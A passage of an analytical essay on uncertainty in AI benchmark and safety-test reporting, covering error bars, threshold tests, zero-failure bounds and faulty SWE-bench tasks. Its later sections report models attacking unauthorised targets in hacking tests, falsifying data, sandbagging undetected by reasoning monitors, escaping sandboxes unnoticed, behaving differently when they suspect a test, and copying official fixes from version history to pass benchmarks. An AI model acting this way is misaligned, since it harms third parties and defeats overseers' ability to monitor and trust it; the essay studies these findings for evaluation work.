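The published maximum will therefore be, on average, 1.27 run-to-run standard deviations above the true value, compared with 0.56 for the best of two runs and 1.16 for the best of five. This calculation includes only run-to-run variation because all the runs use the same questions.

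OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of trials behind Astra's 74.1%, but the score can't come from one complete run, which on 113 tasks can score 73.5% or 74.3% but nothing in between. It takes at least four complete runs to produce 74.1%, with 335 successes in 452 attempts. If Astra varies from run to run about as much as Devstral did, the standard deviation on 113 tasks would be 2.3 points for one run and about 1.2 for an average of four. Reporting the best of six equally good settings would then add 1.5 points.

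The true bias is probably smaller, because Astra's five effort levels are unlikely to be equally good. If only the top two were close, the bias would be about 0.6 points. That would hardly affect the comparison with Fable 5.1, but it could account for Astra's leads over Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.3 points) and Claude Opus 5 (0.4 points) in OpenAI's table.

Companies can easily avoid the problem by fixing the effort level in advance, or by choosing it from one set of runs and publishing the score from a fresh set. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic by default reported the average of five trials at maximum effort. It made an exception for FrontierCode, where the model scored highest at medium effort and Anthropic led with that score.

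### What companies disclose

OpenAI's benchmark table for Astra has no margins of error or trial counts, and the 95% intervals in the system card are for safety tests. The release post does say that one test, on recent software flaws, has 20 tasks. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and the standard error for a single run would be about 11 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. The difference between the two scores is about 2.1 times its standard error, without pairing the results by task, so even a test this small can support a claim about a difference this large.

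Google has disclosed that it ran multiple trials more often than it has given margins of error, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3. Meta gave no margin of error for Muse Spark 1.3's score on DeepSWE. xAI disclosed that Grok 3 made 64 attempts at each question, but these were votes towards a single answer, so readers can infer little from the number about how uncertain the score is.

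Anthropic discloses the most about its capability scores, though mainly in the system card. The card for Fable 5.1 gives the number of tasks and trials for most benchmarks. Its summary table has no margins of error, but several charts show 95% confidence intervals, including those for the chart-reading test Chartography and the medical test HealthBench. The text gives standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. According to Vellum, the table in Anthropic's release post also includes the margin for Terminal-Bench-Science.

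When companies draw error bars, the bars often show one standard error. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the researcher Ian Arawjo found this in almost all the recent examples from AI developers, frequently without a clear label. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported a mathematics system's accuracy with standard errors. A bar of one standard error on each side has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but many readers assume it is nearly certain to contain it. The only report Arawjo had seen that used 95% intervals as error bars came from METR, an independent evaluator.

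The difference matters most when readers check whether two error bars overlap, because bars that just touch can be weak or strong evidence of a real gap, depending on what the bars show. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% bars just touch, this would happen about 0.6% of the time.

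Independent evaluators also report uncertainty inconsistently. Epoch AI plots one standard error. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across an agent's runs. The chance that such a range contains the agent's long-run average on those tasks is about 50% with two runs and about 94% with five.

### Does Anthropic follow its own paper?

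Only in part. The capabilities section of the Fable 5.1 system card compares with Miller's recommendations as follows.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Practice in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give a standard error with each score | Missing from the summary table; present for two benchmarks in the text |
| Adjust for related questions | No adjustment mentioned for Global MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages |
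| Repeat each question | Five trials by default, but one for Global MMLU |
| Report paired differences between models | None |
| Calculate what size of difference the test can detect | None |

Miller also criticised the industry's habit of putting the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is significant. Anthropic's summary table bolds the best score in each row. In one row, Opus 5 scores 89.5% and Fable 5.1 scores 89.1% on a test with 300 problems, a lead of about one problem.

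One of the standard errors may also be too small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Anthropic ran three of its models 15 times on each task (990 trials per model) and Mythos 5.1 ten times (660 trials), and it reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. The simple formula gives 1.6 points for 990 trials and 1.9 for 660, so Anthropic seems to have pooled the trials, which Miller advises against. The correct method would give a figure as low as 1.6 only if the model were almost equally likely to solve every task, which seems unlikely when the tasks include formal proofs, physics simulation and computer-aided design. If success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the standard error would be about 3.8 points.

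Anthropic doesn't describe its method, so this is an inference, but it is consistent with the neighbouring result. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks and a similar number of trials, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, which are too large to come from pooling. Anthropic says the errors are larger because most of these tasks are either very easy or very hard for a given model. That effect is real, but a change of method could also explain much of the difference.

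Anthropic also reports 19.09% "(± 0.92, n=5)" on a legal benchmark with 1,235 problems. The 0.92 could be a standard error, the spread of the five runs or half the width of a confidence interval. In another set of results that Arawjo examined, Anthropic described its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The description is too brief to be certain, but read literally, it means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. The error bars would then leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

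### Does every number need an error bar?

There are reasonable arguments against it. OpenAI's table for Astra is already long, and another 150 numbers would make it harder to read. Some gaps between scores are also too big to need a statistical test. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference of more than four standard errors even with the largest margin Anthropic gives.

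Error bars can mislead too. Arawjo cites experiments in which people treated every value inside the bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. Readers made better judgments when the bar faded out, and Arawjo proposes that AI companies draw their charts this way. Reporting many comparisons can also mislead. In a table with 40 independent comparisons between equally good models, about two would look statistically significant at the 5% level by chance, and a company could put those two in its headline.

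A more serious objection to error bars is that they leave out the errors that often matter most. Meta and Anthropic published scores of 50.3% and 26.9% for the same model on AutomationBench, and no plausible sampling error could explain that gap. Putting "± 3" beside either number might make readers trust it more than they should. Error bars are also calculated as if questions were drawn at random from a population, but benchmark creators don't choose them that way and often pick questions because current models fail them.

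These are good reasons to label an error bar carefully, but not to leave it out. The interval is best read as a minimum, because bad graders or mismatched harnesses can only add to the uncertainty. NIST's draft voluntary guidance on benchmark testing, open for comment until March 31, 2026, also recommends that developers and other evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a test covers, according to ExecutiveGov.

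A company could meet most of the objections by adding two columns to its table, one for the number of tasks and one for the number of trials. Readers could then calculate a rough interval for any row. Paired intervals would be necessary only for the comparisons behind a headline claim, such as OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering. A company that copies its rivals' scores usually lacks the task-by-task results needed to calculate paired intervals. But Datacurve publishes every attempt behind its DeepSWE leaderboard, so anyone can make the paired comparison for the models listed there.

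## How do companies report uncertainty in safety tests?

A low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge can help a company justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards, whereas a low score on a coding benchmark can drive customers away. A high score on a bioweapons test is good evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, since it is very unlikely to answer hundreds of hard virology questions correctly by chance. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model that has it can still fail. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or tools (weak elicitation), or the model may have refused to answer, or recognised the test and behaved differently from how it would in real use.

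### What a company needs to say that an ability is below a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. For each level, OpenAI runs several tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each. To conclude from such tests that a model is below a level, a company needs all of the following to be true:

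- The test covers something an attacker would really need help with.
- A model that scores below the threshold would be of little use to the attacker.
- The testers got the model's best work, including on questions it would normally refuse.
- The score is below the threshold by more than its margin of error.

ProtocolQA, one of the High tests for GPT-6 Astra, illustrates the last condition. It has 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 54%. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct. For a single run, the 95% interval around 45.4% extends to 54.8%, just past the threshold. Repeated trials would narrow the interval slightly, but the threshold is uncertain too, because the 80th percentile of 19 people depends on the scores of a few of them. This result alone therefore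 can't rule out that Astra matches a strong expert. OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise, and treats Astra as High because it passed the thresholds on the other three tests.

Refusals matter even more on a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, where the way they are counted determines whether Astra scores above the 80% threshold. Astra's reported score of 63.3% means 38 correct answers. Counting its 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

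OpenAI publishes both its raw and its adjusted scores. The adjusted score is a sensible upper bound for a safety decision, but it is poor for comparing models, because a model that refuses more will seem more capable. OpenAI says Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to those refusals. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* gives the same explanation and lowers its estimate of Astra's biological ability.

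For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and this largely removes the problem of refusals. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests, but those thresholds are harder to justify. OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. The commentator didn't feel qualified to judge where they should be, and most other readers won't be able to judge either.

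A very low score can also mean the test is flawed. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, a model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told there was only one. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. Astra's score probably reflects how many proteins it named more than what it knows about them.

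### Three reports from 2025, checked against STREAM

STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge a safety test. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025.

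For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the ratings and settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote. Before finalising the ratings, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but they gave different details about it:

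| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Confidence intervals for the virology test | Human scores for the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Yes | No |

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison unfairly favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version.

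The format of the virology test also hid an improvement in o3. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of the o3 report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran it in its recommended format, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published this recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

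Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan. These two abilities would have very different implications for risk.

Taken together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted, and fully met eight. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals could therefore have improved its report a lot. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues draw particular attention to three of these:

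- **An example question.** Companies may worry about revealing dangerous information or contaminating future training data. The researchers suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed.
- **Full details of elicitation.** These can be commercially valuable or help attackers. A company could show them to an independent organisation, which would then confirm publicly that the testing was adequate.
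- **The result that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests, but not the combination of results that would have led to a higher risk rating.

The three reports predate STREAM, which the researchers all helped to write, so the companies weren't breaking a rule they had accepted. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot. They say some others published too little to compare.

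By September 2026, OpenAI had fixed some of these problems. Its system card for Astra uses SecureBio's preferred format for the virology test and gives the number of questions and an expert baseline for all four High tests. The text includes margins of error for some other safety tests but not for the biology scores, and it describes the biology questions without quoting any. OpenAI discloses little more about elicitation than that it tried several methods, including different prompts and supporting software, and it doesn't state how many of the four thresholds a model must pass to count as High. Two of the three omissions that Reed and colleagues stressed therefore remain, and OpenAI has only partly addressed the third.

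### When a model never fails

OpenAI's release post for Astra reports that, in a new test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI created the test in response to an incident in July 2026, when its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, as reported in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI took the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. The model should leave that target alone however often it fails at its assigned problem.

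The usual formula for the standard error gives zero here, so a different calculation is needed. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 clean trials, or 1% after 300.

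Readers therefore need to know *n*, which the text of the system card doesn't give for this test, but they can work out a minimum from other percentages. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra solved its assigned problem 1.3% of the time. A rate that rounds to 1.3% requires at least 75 trials, so the upper limit is 4% or less. OpenAI also writes that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on this test. That rate would require at least 400 trials and lower the limit to about 0.75%, but it may combine several levels of effort.

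Both limits are far below Sol's 48%, so Astra clearly behaved better than Sol on this test. The card gives a different rate for Sol, 55.4%, which may count all attempted attacks, while the 48% may count only successful ones. The gap is similar in an updated version of the test, where Sol attacked the forbidden target in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but each used one of only two planted targets. If Astra's behaviour depended entirely on which target it found, there would be only two observations, and the upper limit would be 78%. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows why more trials with the same two targets would reveal little about other situations. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the zero result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the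 real world.

Another result in the card supports that warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. A model that never oversteps its limits in one test can therefore do so in 12% of runs in another.

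OpenAI does give the number of trials for several other results of zero in the card, including some from tests of "dots", its always-on agents that run on Astra.

| What the testers looked for | Trials with no failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dots continuing after an explicit change of permission | 17 | 16% |
| Dots acting wrongly on misleading hints | 151 | 2.0% |
| Dots obeying malicious emails | 2,638 attempts in 100 chains | 0.11% per attempt, or 3% per chain |
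| Astra falsifying data after a warning about the harm | 20,000 | 0.015% |

In the email test, the attacker used feedback from each attempt to improve the next one. This makes attempts in the same chain related, so the limit per chain is safer to use.

Companies can also undercount failures if their monitors miss some. OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged no behaviour at the highest level of severity. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.0055%, but this holds only if the monitor catches every serious case. If it catches half of them, the limit doubles. UK AISI describes its own counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some instances.

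The same replay produced more useful evidence at the next level down, where Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI published the counts, so readers can check this.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Companies look for signs of this recognition in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In the same assessment, it disclosed that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and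 less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also found that, in UK AISI's own testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 4% of trials can reveal failures. A thousand trials without a failure would then provide only as much evidence as about 40, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. The limit would be higher still if the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so.

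The true effect is probably smaller, because models don't always behave well when they suspect a test. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

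*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the setting is fake.

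Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. UK AISI had found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four earlier models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, according to Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

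OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Other companies could usefully copy this check. It makes it unlikely that stated suspicion explains the improvement, although it can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

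In the same card, the independent evaluator Apollo Research was less reassured by its own results for Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and across its tests, Astra's output expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples at maximum effort.

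### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

These checks depend on the model's written reasoning being trustworthy. OpenAI discloses in its release post for Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) covered the disclosure the day after the release and said that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

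A low score may understate a model's ability if the model underperforms on purpose. In an experiment described in the system card, OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

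Astra did this because OpenAI asked it to. When OpenAI asked it to underperform and mentioned the monitor without telling it to avoid detection, Astra didn't hide what it was doing. OpenAI also found that Astra couldn't conceal the long reasoning that complex tasks require. So the experiment doesn't show that any of Astra's low scores are fake, though it does remove one way OpenAI could have shown that they are real.

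UK AISI has found similar changes in several models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, UK AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

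That 45% success rate excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, the model both agreed and succeeded about 16% of the time. The 45% is a better measure of what the model can do. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither number is an estimate of what ordinary customers would see.

Companies sometimes also disclose mistakes in their own testing. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. It also reported finding errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Such disclosures give readers a reason to trust a company's results less, but a company that reports no errors may not have looked for them.

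Even a well-run test can become too easy to set an upper limit on a model's ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when the model can complete it half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them has a time horizon of at least several hours, but the results can't show whether it is ten hours or a hundred. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November it measured horizons of up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

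## What happens when the benchmark itself is faulty?

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other AI companies to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard coding benchmark, and to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the advice in July after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Running more trials wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a faulty test rejects the same correct solution every time.

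### How a bug fix becomes a test

SWE-bench, created in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, which is a fault report or change request that the project's developers have already resolved. They did so in a pull request, a package of code changes that also contains new tests. The model sees only the issue and the old code, and the evaluator runs the developers' new tests to check whether the model's code resolves the issue.

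The developers wrote these tests to check their own solution, so other valid solutions can fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user points out that the library ignores a setting called "copy". The developers decided to warn people that the setting would be removed, and the test requires the exact wording of their warning, which they had settled in a discussion the model can't read.

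OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety assessments, where a score that is too low could hide a dangerous ability, so it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with all the reviewers' labels. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed many impossible tasks and that the increase didn't come only from dropping hard ones.

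### The February audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI audited it, which was slow by the standards of the field. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 23, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

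They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details specific to the developers' solution. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the issue doesn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution included a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could get every diagram right and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

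A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows the second kind of fault. The original pull request fixed three issues. The model is given a description of only one, but the tests check all three.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, a distinction that some press coverage missed. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

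OpenAI's audit would also have missed most tests that accept wrong solutions, since these would be among the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which the engineers didn't review. Other evidence suggests that the tests are too easy to pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers judged solutions that had passed Verified's tests and would have rejected roughly half. METR cautions that a human developer would have had a chance to revise the work after feedback. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) uses a separate set of 303 tasks built around requirements that human reviewers had raised in real projects. Of 644 solutions that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) broke one of these requirements, even though the models had been told about them.

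### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a parameter of that name added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. If the model solved all 31 tasks in a single run, they added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

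OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the official solution and 15 turns to elicit details. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks.

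The published example for Gemini is more convincing than the one for Claude. Gemini received only the identification number of a Django task, and it returned the subject of the issue and the corrected line of code. It could hardly have done this without seeing the task or the fix in training. In the Claude example, GPT-5 told Opus 4.5 that a change to the astronomy library Astropy had stopped an automatic conversion, and asked it to quote the code involved. Opus quoted it correctly, but the official fix deletes those lines, so they are part of the old code, which every model can read during the test. Opus had clearly memorised some of Astropy, but this reply doesn't establish that it had memorised the fix.

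OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks each model remembered, so nobody can work out how many points to subtract from each score. It also acknowledges that the three models probably differed in ability, so the probe is a poor way to decide which company's scores are the most inflated. A model that recalls a fix after 15 turns of questioning also might not recall it while working on the task.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites 2024 work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older benchmarks of short programming problems. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

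### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and retracted

Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, also sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, the 731 public tasks come only from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected this legal risk to deter companies from training on the code. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI reported no comparable check of Pro's tests before it recommended the benchmark.

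The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned of faults in the benchmark. It reports a check of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help, in which the most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this. In another, from a program called flipt, the tests reject a correct solution because they preserve a mistake by the original developers, who made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of".

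The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, nevertheless added the benchmark to its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. CAIS noticed that Pro's creators had left the project's version history in the test environment, where a model could look up the official fix. It prevented such lookups in its own copy.

In late May, Datacurve published an audit of Pro together with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the solutions really worked. Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

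VentureBeat also reports that about a third of Pro's verdicts were wrong. That figure is the sum of 24% and 8.5%, which can only be added if both are shares of all the attempts. The estimate is less precise than 900 attempts would suggest, because the attempts cover only 30 tasks. If the tests for any given task were either always right or always wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points in either direction.

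Datacurve had an obvious stake in the result, although it published its data so that others could check it. The near-perfect marks for DeepSWE deserve more suspicion than the poor ones for Pro. Datacurve changed DeepSWE's grading a month later, and Anthropic has complained that DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit only one solution, the same fault Datacurve found in Pro. Datacurve's conclusion about Pro agrees with the earlier LessWrong post and with what OpenAI found later.

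OpenAI announced its second audit on July 9, 2026, according to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026). By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better harnesses may explain part of that rise. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5, whereas the best score on Scale AI's standardised leaderboard in June was 59.1%, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*.

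OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage review of a benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first group, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five human engineers reviewed each task, and the group judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test requires two.

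OpenAI doesn't describe any check of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. It also doesn't mention mixing sound tasks in with the flagged ones, which would have shown whether the engineers were too quick to call a task broken. OpenAI's estimate of 30% could therefore be too high or too low, but a commenter on the LessWrong post independently audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so it is compatible with OpenAI's estimate.

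### How can a model score 80% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

A task counts as broken if its result is unreliable, and some broken tasks are easy to pass. The two counts in OpenAI's audit let us calculate how many broken tasks Fable 5 must have passed.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
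| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Even if Fable 5 solved every sound task and passed every task with lax tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. Some of these may have had lax tests as a secondary fault, because the engineers often gave a task several labels.

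A model can also pass by guessing well. In the pylint task, the same file has a helper function called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might well choose the name `get_annotation`. A model could also recall the fix from memory, or copy it from the version history if the harness allows that. Readers can't tell from the published score which of these a model did.

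Broken tasks would do little harm to a ranking if they affected every model equally. But suppose a share *b* of the tasks is broken, and a model passes a share *s* of the sound tasks and a share *f* of the broken ones. Its score is then:

score = (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *f*

If *b* is 30%, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks and passes 20% of the broken ones scores 69%. A weaker model that solves 80% of the sound tasks but passes 60% of the broken ones, perhaps because it has memorized them, scores 74% and ranks higher.

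Datacurve's audit suggests that models differ in this way. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 looked up the official fix in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed on Pro. Looking up the fix accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The finding applies to Anthropic's published scores only if Anthropic left the version history in place when it ran the test.

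### Did OpenAI gain from the change?

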